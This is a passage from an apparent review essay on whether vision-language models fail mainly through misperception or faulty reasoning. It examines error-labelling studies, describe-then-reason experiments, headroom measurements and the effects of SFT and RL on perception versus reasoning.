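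Other counts are lower. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning and then examined by hand 200 of its errors on Geometry3K, MMK12, LogicVista and MathVerse. They attributed 67% to perception, such as matching $x$ with the wrong side of a figure. The rest were faulty inferences, arithmetic mistakes, and final answers that contradicted the reasoning. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to perception.

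The three counts used different models, problems and judges, any of which could explain the spread from 51% to 87%. In all three, though, perception errors account for more than half of the failures.

### Why the earliest mistake tends to be perceptual

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. They divide the work into four steps: reading the examples, inferring the rule, reading the test item, and applying the rule. They state that they label each error by the earliest step that failed. This is reasonable, since a model that misreads the examples has little chance of inferring the right rule. But because reading comes first, a solution with both perception and reasoning errors nearly always counts as a perceptual failure. Haiku's task had a similar bias because it involved looking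 for perception errors but not reasoning errors.

The simple model used earlier, in which a system reads the facts correctly with probability $p$ and reasons correctly with probability $r$, shows how large the bias can be. If both are 0.6, the system fails on 1 − 0.36 = 64% of questions. It misreads 40% of them, so labelling failures by the first mistake makes 40/64 = 62.5% of failures perceptual, although the two abilities are equally weak. Labelling by the last mistake would make 37.5% perceptual.

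Perfect perception would also rescue only some of the failures with a perceptual label, because the system would still reason badly on the others. The share of failures that it would fix is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,r}{1-pr} = \underbrace{\frac{1-p}{1-pr}}_{\text{labelled perceptual}} \times\; r$$

or 37.5% in this example.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) give an example from *VRIQ*, their benchmark of puzzles like those in IQ tests. OpenAI's o3, which could crop images and run code, spent 352 seconds on a matrix of black and white circles. It miscounted the circles in some cells, so its earliest mistake was perceptual. But it also never found the rule, that circles black in both of the first two columns disappear in the third, so correct counts might not have been enough.

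### Describing each image before looking for the rule

Wang, Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on labels, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy, but models score poorly. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspected that the models fail to see objects that people recognise at a glance, whereas many researchers take the poor scores as a sign of weak reasoning. They point out that people also struggle with the same puzzle when it is written as rows of numbers.

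They used three datasets of this type:

- Mini-ARC has the same format as ARC, with smaller grids and simpler rules.
- Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of line drawings, where one group shares a concept that the other lacks, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows six arrangements of objects and whether each one activates a board. The model must say whether a new arrangement would activate it, would not, or leaves the matter open.

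In the first stage, a VLM describes each image, following instructions to attend to things like objects, colours and shapes. It sees only one image at a time, so it can't write down the rule that connects them. In the second stage, a VLM receives the images and their descriptions and solves the puzzle.

When one model did both stages, accuracy rose by 11 to 13 points. GPT-4o went from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. LLaVA-1.5, an older and much weaker open model, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

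They then had GPT-4o write the descriptions for ACRE and LLaVA-1.5 solve the problems from them. This combination scored 82.5%, compared with 93% when GPT-4o answered directly, so better descriptions closed most of the 71-point gap between the two models. They conclude that the gap comes mainly from perception. They did not test the opposite combination, in which GPT-4o reasons from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, so the experiment can't show how much a stronger reasoner alone would have raised the score.

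Describing the images first also gives the model extra reasoning steps, which might help even if its perception stayed the same. None of the experiment's configurations adds the same number of steps without descriptions, so the extra steps might explain the gains of 11 to 13 points. They don't explain the jump from 34.5% to 82.5%, because both of those runs had two stages and differed only in who wrote the descriptions.

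The scores also need a correction for guessing. ACRE has three possible answers, so if the success rate counts single questions, LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as chance when it used its own descriptions of the scenes. It could barely do the task until GPT-4o described them.

The descriptions may also contain more than perception. In the paper's example of an ARC puzzle, a block of four cells in one corner of the grid encodes how far to rotate a green shape in another corner. Someone who picks out those four cells as a single object has already done part of the work of finding the rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues count recognising objects as perception and instruct the model to do it.

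### What happened to the errors

Wang, Huang and colleagues labelled the errors on 50 Mini-ARC tasks, 50 ACRE tasks and 100 Bongard-LOGO tasks, and report that about 80% were perceptual. The table combines the errors from their two perception steps into one total and those from their two reasoning steps into another. Each cell gives the number of errors when the model answered directly, then the number when it had the descriptions.

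| Puzzles and solver | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 | 44 → 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 | 38 → 27 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 | 38 → 32 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4o's descriptions | 32 → 0 | 6 → 9 | 38 → 9 |

When the models answered directly, 103 of 120 errors (86%) were perceptual. With their own descriptions, the models made 41 fewer perception errors but only 24 fewer errors overall, because reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. Many of the failures that began with a misreading evidently also had a second problem. If 24 out of 41 is typical, correct reading would have fixed about 60 of the 120 failures, or half rather than 86%.

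This estimate is crude, and the results differ by dataset. On ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions eliminated all 32 perception errors and reduced total errors by 29, so a better description nearly always helped when an error was labeled perceptual. On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell by 15 but total errors fell by only 7.

Wang, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They took 60 problems that their trained model had got wrong by misreading the image and gave them to a version whose training also rewarded reliance on the image. That version answered 41% correctly, misread the image again on 24%, and made a different kind of mistake on 25%. Some of the 41% may be luck, since they sample answers at random and the first model might also have solved some of the problems on a second attempt.

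### Do misreadings predict wrong answers?

A model can misread part of an image and still answer correctly. To tell whether misreadings cause failures, we also need to know how often they occur in correct answers, which most error counts leave out.

In the first version of the VRIQ study, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested perception and reasoning separately for each puzzle a model got wrong. They used perception probes to check whether the model could identify one visible detail, such as the number of red circles. They used a reasoning probe to check whether it could reach the right conclusion when given the relevant facts and the rule in words. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 56% of failures involved a failed perception probe alone, 1% a failed reasoning probe alone, and 43% both.

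They concluded that the models' problem was almost entirely perceptual, and suggested that the 43% were mostly perception errors that spread into the reasoning. But the reasoning probe contains no image, so a model can't fail it by misreading one. In about 44% of the failures, the model couldn't apply the rule even when given the facts in writing. The probe also states the rule, so it doesn't test whether the model could have found the rule itself. They ran the probes only on failed puzzles, so the models may have failed the perception probes just as often on puzzles they solved.

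Some failures also fit neither label. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) sorts errors using similar probes, but has a separate category for problems where the model passes both the perception probes and the text version, yet fails when it has to read the image and reason at once.

The revised version of VRIQ replaces the probes with descriptions. Each model describes the puzzle, reasons about it and answers in one response. GPT-5.2 then compares the description with a human-verified reference and marks it correct or faulty. Human annotators agreed with 92.8% of its 1,045 verdicts. The published counts cover right answers as well as wrong ones, which allows the missing comparison between the two.

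| Model | Errors on 209 puzzles | Errors with a faulty description | Accuracy when description correct | Accuracy when description faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 153 | 141 (92%) | 52% (13 of 25) | 23% (43 of 184) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101 | 61 (60%) | 69% (90 of 130) | 23% (18 of 79) |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 14 (44%) | 91% (175 of 193) | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 3 (16%) | 91% (163 of 179) | 90% (27 of 30) |
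| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 4 (16%) | 88% (156 of 177) | 88% (28 of 32) |

The three older models are much less likely to answer correctly when the description is faulty. In those cases, the two small ones score about 23%, no better than picking one of the four options at random.

For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a faulty description makes no visible difference. Either these models saw more than they wrote down, or their mistakes concerned details that didn't matter for the answer. Either way, there is little reason to blame perception for the 3 or 4 errors with faulty descriptions. GPT-5.2 was told to judge only whether a description was accurate, not whether it was good enough to solve the puzzle. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that the label measures the description and doesn't directly show what the model represents internally.

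This is the best evidence here that perception errors may not dominate in the strongest models, but it has limits. It includes only a small number of faulty descriptions from the two newest models. The 209 puzzles also seem easy, since GPT-4o solved 85% of them but only 54% of VRIQ's photographic puzzles and 30% of its abstract ones. They leave out figure rotation and three-dimensional objects, and Claude Opus 5 scored 24% on abstract puzzles about three-dimensional objects, about the same as guessing.

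### Showing the model where to look

V-Star is a benchmark of questions about small details in high-resolution images, such as the colour of an object or which side of a road it is on. In *Perceive-to-Reason*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B the true boxes around the relevant objects and the cropped regions. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 90.6%, so the error rate fell by about half. The gain was about 9 points both on questions about attributes (79.1% to 87.8%) and on questions about spatial relations (85.5% to 94.7%).

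Li and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inability to find the right evidence, but another of their experiments suggests a different reading. They asked the same model, without further training, to draw its own boxes, then gave it the image with those boxes marked and the regions cropped. It scored 89.0%. Using the true boxes instead added only 1.6 points, so the model could usually find the object when asked to. Most of the gain came from having the model locate the object first and then view it again in a separate crop. This is still evidence about perception, but the model had more trouble seeing the object in detail than finding it.

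The errors that remain with true boxes may still be perception errors, because a model can misread an object after finding it. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-4B found the right bicycle but called its yellow frame black.

### Remaining errors and past gains

Error labels, like the perfect-perception tests on GQA, describe the errors a model still makes, not how it came to make fewer. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, 20 by misreading the image and 20 by faulty reasoning. Its successor gets 20 wrong, 18 by misreading and 2 by faulty reasoning. Misreading now causes 90% of the errors, but better perception accounts for only 2 of the 20 points gained.

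A high perceptual share can therefore result from progress in reasoning. Perceptual errors make up 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and 51.3% of the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, as expected if the newer model's reasoning had improved more than its perception. But the two studies used different problems and labelled the errors separately, so the difference could also come from the labelling. Testing the explanation would require labelling both models' errors on the same questions by the same rule, then comparing the number of errors instead of the percentages.

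## Which would help a given model more, better sight or a stronger reasoner?

Error labels show where a solution first went wrong, but not whether correcting that mistake would have produced the right answer. Some researchers instead give a model outside help with one ability at a time and count how many of its answers change.

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) splits the task between a VLM, which describes the image in words, and a text-only language model, which answers the question from that description. Differences in accuracy measure how well the VLMs perceive when the language model is held fixed, and how well the language models reason when the VLM is held fixed. The language model also writes the VLM a hint based on the question, such as "the heights of all bars and their values", but the VLM doesn't see the question itself.

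They tested combinations on MMStar, the benchmark on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B did no better than chance without the images. The table gives accuracy for three of their four reasoners.

| Reasoner | LLaVA-v1.5-7B describes | LLaVA-NeXT-34B describes | GPT-4V describes | GPT-4o describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.5% | 44.1% | 48.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.5% | 47.7% | 51.3% | 59.3% |

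Replacing the weakest describer with the strongest adds 16 to 21 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 70B as the reasoner adds 4.6 points when GPT-4o describes the images and nothing when LLaVA-v1.5-7B does. These results show that a stronger reasoner doesn't help when the description lacks the necessary facts. They don't show that perception matters more in general, because the describers differ much more in quality than the reasoners do.

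GPT-4o scored 61% when it described the image and then reasoned from its own description, and 61.6% when it answered directly, so putting the image into words barely lowered its score on this benchmark.

### Measuring headroom

Yang, Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 paper *Perception or Reasoning?* supplied the idea of headroom, turned this design into a measurement for individual models. Yang and colleagues call it Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). It starts from $F$, the set of questions that a target model gets wrong on a benchmark, and tries two kinds of help:

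- For perception, a stronger reference model describes the image without seeing the question, and the target answers using that description. $P$ is the set of errors this corrects.
- For reasoning, the target describes the image without seeing the question, and the reference model answers from the target's description. $R$ is the set of errors this corrects, counting only questions that the reference model can also answer from the image itself.

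The two kinds of headroom are shares of the target's errors:

$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

The reference models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and an error counted as corrected if help from either one was enough. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to find the output at which demand and supply cross on an economics graph. It read the crossing point as 500. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 400 when given GPT-5.6 Luna's description, which listed (400, 600) as a point on both lines.

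The method assumes that a model's description contains roughly what the model saw. To check this, Yang and colleagues had each target answer once from the image and once from its own description. Accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower on average with the description, and the two scores were strongly correlated across models and benchmarks ($R^2 = 0.97$). But because the benchmarks range from very easy to very hard, the correlation would be strong even if the two runs disagreed on many individual questions.

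The study tested four models on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. The table shows perceptual headroom, then reasoning headroom, for five of the benchmarks and for the mean of all 17.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| MMMU | 0.41 / 0.64 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.54 |
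| MathVista | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.09 |
| MathVerse | 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.23 |
| MME | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.51 |
| Mean of 17 | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.36 |

For all four models, help with perception corrected more errors on average than help with reasoning, but the balance varied by benchmark. MMMU, which has college-level questions, leaves more room for improvement from better reasoning, as expected. MathVista is also supposed to test reasoning, but it leaves two to three times as much room for improvement from better perception as from better reasoning. The ability that limits performance on a benchmark can also differ between models. On MME, a broad test of visual abilities, the two Qwen models gain more from help with reasoning, while Gemma 3 27B gains much more from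 help with perception.

Headroom is a share of a model's errors, so its value in points depends on how often the model is wrong. Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 75% of PerceptionBench wrong, so its perceptual headroom of 0.42 there amounts to about 32 points. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, its perceptual headroom is 0.70, but it gets only 8% wrong, so the gain would be about 6 points. The ScienceQA figure also rests on only about 17 errors in the sample of 200. Because the method looks only at errors, it misses any correct answers that the help would have made wrong.

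### How fair is the comparison?

Help with perception had more chances to succeed. In the main description of the method, the target model answers once from the reference model's description alone and once from the description and the image, and one success is enough. With two reference models, that makes four attempts per error. Help with reasoning gets only two attempts, and the reference model must also pass the check on the original image.

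Some corrections will be due to luck, particularly on multiple-choice questions. If every attempt were an independent guess among four options, four attempts would correct $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$ of the errors, while two would correct 44% before the extra check. Real attempts are far from independent, so the true bias must be smaller, but it could account for some of the 3 to 12 points by which mean perceptual headroom exceeds reasoning headroom. The paper's appendix mentions only the attempts that include the image, and if those were the only ones, each kind of help had two attempts. Yang and colleagues could have estimated the effect of luck by counting how many errors disappear when the target gets its own description back.

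The estimate of reasoning headroom may also be too low, because a description written without seeing the question can omit a detail that the target model saw, and the method then misses a reasoning error.

The two sets of corrected errors overlap considerably. Yang and colleagues also publish the size of each set relative to the two combined, from which the overlap can be calculated. These are approximate figures for Qwen3-VL-4B.

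| Benchmark | Only perception help works | Only reasoning help works | Either works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 35% | 6% | 7% | 52% |
| MMMU | 14% | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| MathVista | 12% | 3% | 3% | 82% |
| MathVerse | 4% | 13% | 16% | 67% |
| MME | 9% | 18% | 29% | 44% |

On MMMU, either better perception or a stronger reasoner corrects the largest group of the target model's errors. A stronger reasoner can answer these questions from the target's own description of the image, and the target can answer them when given a better description.

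On MathVista, 74–82% of each of the four models' errors remain whichever kind of help the model receives, so the larger perceptual headroom accounts for only a small part of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may need both kinds of help at once, which the method never gives. Others may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match with the expected answer. Yang and colleagues list MathVista among their multiple-choice benchmarks, but it also has free-form questions, so a correct number in an unexpected form could count as an error whatever help the model receives.

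### Why error labels blame perception more

These figures look very different from the error counts in the previous section, where Wang, Guo and colleagues attributed 67% of a model's errors on four benchmarks, including MathVerse, to perception. Here, help with perception corrects only 19–21% of errors on MathVerse, and help with reasoning corrects 21–34%. The figures don't directly contradict each other, because the models and questions differ.

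Some gap is expected, because in the simple model used earlier, perfect perception corrects only a share $r$ of the errors labelled perceptual, where $r$ is the chance of reasoning correctly. But this can't explain the large gap on MathVista. In a study that used MathVista and two similar sets, 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors were labelled perceptual. Perceptual headroom on MathVista is 0.15 to 0.24, so $r$ would have to be between about 0.17 and 0.28 to explain the gap. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B answered about two thirds of those questions correctly, which requires $r$ to be at least two thirds.

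The questions a model misreads may also be the ones it finds hardest to reason about, which would lower $r$ for those questions. The descriptions may also omit needed details. A paragraph written without knowledge of the question may not say which angle is opposite the side of length 73, and in that case the "better perception" in the experiment is far from perfect. Perceptual headroom measures how much a particular kind of text helps, so it can underestimate the gain from actually seeing better.

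### Does headroom predict gains from reinforcement learning?

Yang and colleagues compared headroom with the gains from reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct final answers. Gains were smaller where perceptual headroom was larger, and larger where reasoning help fixed a larger share of the correctable errors ($|R| / |P \cup R|$). They conclude that current RL makes better use of room to improve reasoning than of room to improve perception, though they present this as a trend across benchmarks and not a prediction for any single one.

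As a rough check, the table uses their published scores to compare perceptual headroom before training with the relative gain from GRPO, an RL method that compares several sampled answers to the same question.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B: headroom | Qwen3-VL-2B: gain | Qwen3-VL-4B: headroom | Qwen3-VL-4B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 0.22 | +34% | 0.32 | +22% |
| MMMU | 0.41 | +5% | 0.46 | +3% |
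| PerceptionBench | 0.43 | −6% | 0.42 | +4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.46 | +11% | 0.43 | +6% |
| VisNumBench | 0.54 | +1% | 0.54 | +5% |
| MME | 0.55 | +8% | 0.38 | 0% |
| ScienceQA | 0.73 | +2% | 0.70 | +2% |

The correlation between headroom and gain is −0.65 for the smaller model and −0.48 for the larger one, which agrees with the reported trend. But this depends on MATH-Vision, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems. Without it, the correlations are 0.02 and 0.08. The correlation with reasoning is 0.42 for the smaller model but only 0.01 for the larger. Yang and colleagues' trend lines also cover a second RL algorithm, which may make their pattern steadier than the one here.

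Starting scores could produce the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-4B starts at 91.7% on ScienceQA, so its relative gain can't exceed about 9%, whereas Qwen3-VL-2B starts at 13.5% on MATH-Vision and could in principle raise its score more than sevenfold. Easy benchmarks also tend to have high headroom in this data, since a frontier model's help corrects most of the few remaining errors. Seven benchmarks with such different starting points are therefore weak evidence that RL improves reasoning more than perception, though it may well do so.

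### True attributes against a perfect solver

Ogata and colleagues ran a more even comparison on their made-up animal categories, each defined by one example and a few counterexamples. They replaced either the model's reading of the pictures with the true attributes, or its reasoning with a logic program. The program eliminates every attribute the counterexamples rule out, and guesses if the model's readings leave a conflict.

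This design improves on PARA by making each correction as strong as it can be and by scoring all the questions, including any that a correction turns from right to wrong. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on animals in the category and the accuracy on animals outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Own reading, own reasoning | True attributes, own reasoning | Own reading, perfect solver |
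|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.587 | 0.683 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.714 | 0.777 | 0.828 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.721 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.517 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.563 | 0.906 | 0.638 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.681 | 0.959 | 0.718 |

The perfect solver helped nine of the 16 models more than the true attributes did, including all five Qwen3-VL models. The true attributes helped the other seven more, and six of those belong to the InternVL3.5 family. This split is consistent with how well the models recognise textures. With five textures to choose from, Qwen3-VL-32B named the right one 91% of the time and InternVL3.5-14B only 39%. Each decision involves three to seven pictures, so misreading one texture is often enough to make the decision wrong.

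Reasoning failures are also more common when the model must combine two counterexamples that each rule out one attribute. Given the true attributes, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.717 on these problems. It scored 0.954 when a single counterexample differed from the example only in the defining attribute, which rules out the other two attributes at once. A program that uses the same attribute lists solves both kinds perfectly.

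Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and found that help with perception corrected slightly more of their errors on average than help with reasoning. On the category task, better reasoning helps both models far more. The results are compatible because the category task requires only three easily named attributes per picture, followed by a chain of eliminations. A model can therefore be perception-limited on one task and not on another.

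The two models that did worse with the true attributes in writing than with the pictures were Qwen3-VL-2B (0.460 against 0.530) and Gemma 4 12B (0.553 against 0.610). Qwen's drop means little because both its scores are near chance, but Gemma's is harder to dismiss. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) likewise focuses on Qwen2.5 and Pixtral models that do better on a task shown as an image than on the same task in text.

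### The language model's part in seeing

Prism and PARA both attribute perception to the describing model and reasoning to the answering model. But a describing VLM also contains a language model, and if that language model is small, the VLM may describe images badly even if its vision encoder works well.

Qiao and colleagues compared two LLaVA-NeXT models on MMStar, with language models of 7 and 34 billion parameters. The models scored 37.6% and 51.6% when they answered directly, and 40.3% and 44.0% when GPT-3.5 answered from their descriptions of the images, so the gap shrank from 14 points to under 4. Qiao and colleagues concluded that the size of the language model has little effect on perception in open models, and that the small models are limited mostly by their reasoning.

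Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, tested this with much smaller models. They built four VLMs with the same vision encoder and training data but with language models of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. From the largest to the smallest, performance fell by 48% on locating objects and by 38% on one test of judging which images look alike. It fell much less on tasks that rely on general knowledge.

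They then used the Prism design to shrink the language model in one role at a time. A single model wrote the hints for every run, so poorer hints couldn't explain a small describer's lower scores. Shrinking the describer's language model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered scores by an average of 15 points on benchmarks resembling the training data and 7 points on MMStar. Shrinking the reasoner's language model had a similar effect. Even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions, the describer's size mattered about as much as the reasoner's. In mathematics, however, a smaller describer made little difference.

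The same pattern appears in other developers' models. The supplement to *Downscaling Intelligence* reports that using a smaller describer from the same family lowered MMStar scores by 4.3 points for InternVL2.5 (8 to 2 billion parameters) and 5.3 points for Gemma 3 (12 to 4 billion).

Several differences explain why Qiao and colleagues saw a smaller effect. Their smallest LLaVA describers had 7 billion parameters. They also trained two describers of their own, with language models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, on image captions, and Endo and Yeung-Levy found that caption training reduces the harm from a small language model. A weak reasoner can also hide differences between descriptions. These two describers scored 43.3% and 43.7% when GPT-3.5 answered the questions, but 42.0% and 45.9% when Llama 3 70B did.

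It's unclear how much of the describer's loss comes from worse perception. Qiao and colleagues noticed that larger language models write more detailed descriptions and follow the hints better. Their 7-billion-parameter model didn't mention a man's hair when the hint asked about it, though it may have registered the hair. Endo and Yeung-Levy argue instead that small models can't learn the many skills needed to extract visual facts. To support this, they trained describers to write down the details relevant to each question, which raised the smallest one's score from 77.6% to 82.8% on the familiar benchmarks and from 40.4% to 44.0% on MMStar. That training could have improved the describers' perception or their writing.

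Passing everything through text can also lower accuracy, though GPT-4o's result doesn't show this. Endo and Yeung-Levy's VLM with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model averaged 76.8% on the familiar benchmarks when it answered directly. The average fell to 69.4% when a larger, 4-billion-parameter language model answered from the VLM's descriptions. In one of their examples, with an improved describer, the description mentions two guitarists and a third musician "playing an instrument". The reasoner answers that two people are playing guitar, but the right answer is three. From the score alone, an experimenter might conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't help this model, when the description had left out the fact the reasoner needed.

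### Visual information that goes unused

Better sight could mean a better vision encoder, or a language model that makes better use of the encoder it has. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open VLMs with their own vision encoders on six mostly visual tasks, such as judging depth or finding the same point in two images. To test an encoder alone, they read the answer directly from its features, without a question in words. The encoders did well, but the full VLMs often fell to nearly chance.

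They tested three explanations:

- The visual information might degrade inside the language model. They read the features at every layer and got about the same accuracy as from the encoder, so it doesn't.
- The wording of the prompt might be at fault. Training a few extra prompt vectors helped a little, and the benefit levelled off after one to five of them.
- The language model might fail to use the information. They fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately, and fine-tuning the language model helped most.

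The last test is less decisive than the first, because a language model usually has far more parameters than the other two parts and so may have more capacity to learn a new task. The layer-by-layer reading is stronger evidence because it shows that the information was available when the model answered wrongly. The answers in these tasks are also hard to put into words, and other questions may depend more on the encoder. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that VLMs do best when what they must recognise has a clear name, and worse when they must match shapes or local regions.

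The layers of the language model also do some of the visual work. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for outlining objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features of three VLMs by blocking some of the attention inside their vision encoders, and the language models largely made up for the loss. Seeing little change after swapping in a worse encoder therefore doesn't show that the encoder's quality is irrelevant, since the language model may be doing more of the perceiving.

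The problem may also lie in the connection between the vision model and the language model. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear mapping aligns the two models' internal representations. They trace this to the data and therefore expect it to persist in larger models. VLMs built from better-aligned parts had fewer failures, but this is only a correlation, since those parts may also be better in other ways.

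PARA can't tell whether a model's encoder missed a visual detail or its language model failed to describe it. Suppose the encoder records the curve of a fish's tail, but the language model leaves the curve out of its description. A stronger reasoner can't answer from that description, but it can answer from another model's description that includes the curve. PARA therefore counts the error toward perceptual headroom, although a better encoder would not have corrected it.

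## When post-training raises scores, which ability has improved?

Headroom estimates what a model could still gain. Post-training experiments can show what a model did gain, because researchers can score it before and after. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model studies worked solutions, and training raises the probability of each token in them. In RL, the model writes several solutions of its own to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, the RL method in most of the studies below, converts the reward $R_i$ of each solution into

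$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and applies this number to every token in the solution. Neither method, in its standard form, distinguishes tokens that describe the image from tokens that reason about it.

### Puzzles with known contents

Wu and colleagues scored perception and reasoning separately, before and after training, on the Sudoku and graph-colouring pictures described earlier. The perception score is the share of pictures that a model transcribes without error. The reasoning score is the share of puzzles it solves when given the correct transcription.

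On 500 puzzles of each kind, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B both started near zero in perception and reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,000 examples raised reasoning scores by 44 to 68 points, depending on the model and puzzle. Perception scores rose much less. On Sudoku, they rose by 9.8 points for Qwen and 0.2 for InternVL. As a result, InternVL solved only 0.8% of the Sudoku pictures, even though its reasoning score had risen by 44.8 points.

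The perception score understates how much the models learned to see. If errors are independent, a model that reads each cell of an 81-cell Sudoku grid correctly 97% of the time transcribes only about 8% of grids perfectly, while one that reads 99% of cells correctly transcribes about 44% perfectly. Reading could improve considerably before the score moved much. The experiment gives stronger evidence that perception limited the final score than that the models barely improved at reading the pictures.

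### Too few tokens about the image

Each SFT solution contains a short transcription followed by a long derivation that Wu and colleagues took from a text-only reasoning model. The transcription makes up 2.2% of the tokens in graph colouring and 2.5% in Sudoku. Standard SFT averages its loss over all tokens, so perception accounted for only 1.3% of the loss when Qwen trained on graph colouring.

To test whether this imbalance mattered, they averaged the loss separately over the perception tokens $p$ and the reasoning tokens $r$, and set the balance with a weight $\lambda$:

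$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_p}{|p|} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_r}{|r|}$$

They tried five values of $\lambda$ and NGDiff, a method that sets the weights automatically by giving less weight to the part with the larger gradient. The table shows the share of puzzles solved from the picture.

| Training | Graph colouring, Qwen | Graph colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
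|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 9.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Best fixed weight | 21.0% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| NGDiff | 25.0% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 19.0% |

Choosing the best of five weights slightly inflates that row's score, but NGDiff involves no such choice and did at least as well. Gains of 10 to 18 points on 500 puzzles are too large to be due to chance, and only the balance of the loss had changed. This is strong evidence that standard SFT undertrained perception because so few tokens concerned it.

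The effect should be smaller outside these puzzles. Earlier work found that perception takes up 17.6% of the tokens in ordinary VLM solutions, and 12–14% after RL. When Qwen3-VL-2B was fine-tuned on general visual questions, NGDiff added 3.3 points on HallusionBench, 1.3 on MMMU-Pro, and nothing on MathVerse.

### Does it help to train perception first?

A heavier weight on perception improved the transcriptions but slowed the gains in reasoning, because training had a fixed number of steps. To test whether this trade-off arose only because the models began with poor perception, Wu and colleagues first trained them with SFT on transcription alone, then trained both abilities together as before. The trade-off remained, and the final score was still highest at an intermediate weight.

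A head start in perception therefore didn't stop the two abilities from competing in joint training. *From Seeing to Thinking* reports that its separate training stages improve post-training. This makes separate training useful, but it doesn't mean that perception and reasoning occupy separate parts of the model.

### A reward that follows reasoning

For the RL experiments, Wu and colleagues started from SFT models with matched perception and reasoning scores. RL again improved reasoning more than perception in both models and on both puzzles.

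Token counts didn't explain the result in this case. After standard RL on graph colouring, Qwen transcribed 22.6% of the pictures correctly and solved 18.8%. Giving the transcription half the weight in the RL update cut correct transcriptions to 2.2% and correct solutions to 13.2%.

They attribute the imbalance to the reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Across 2,500 sampled solutions per setting, the reward's correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning and 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. The correlation with perception is lower, they argue, because a good transcription earns a reward only if the reasoning after it succeeds.

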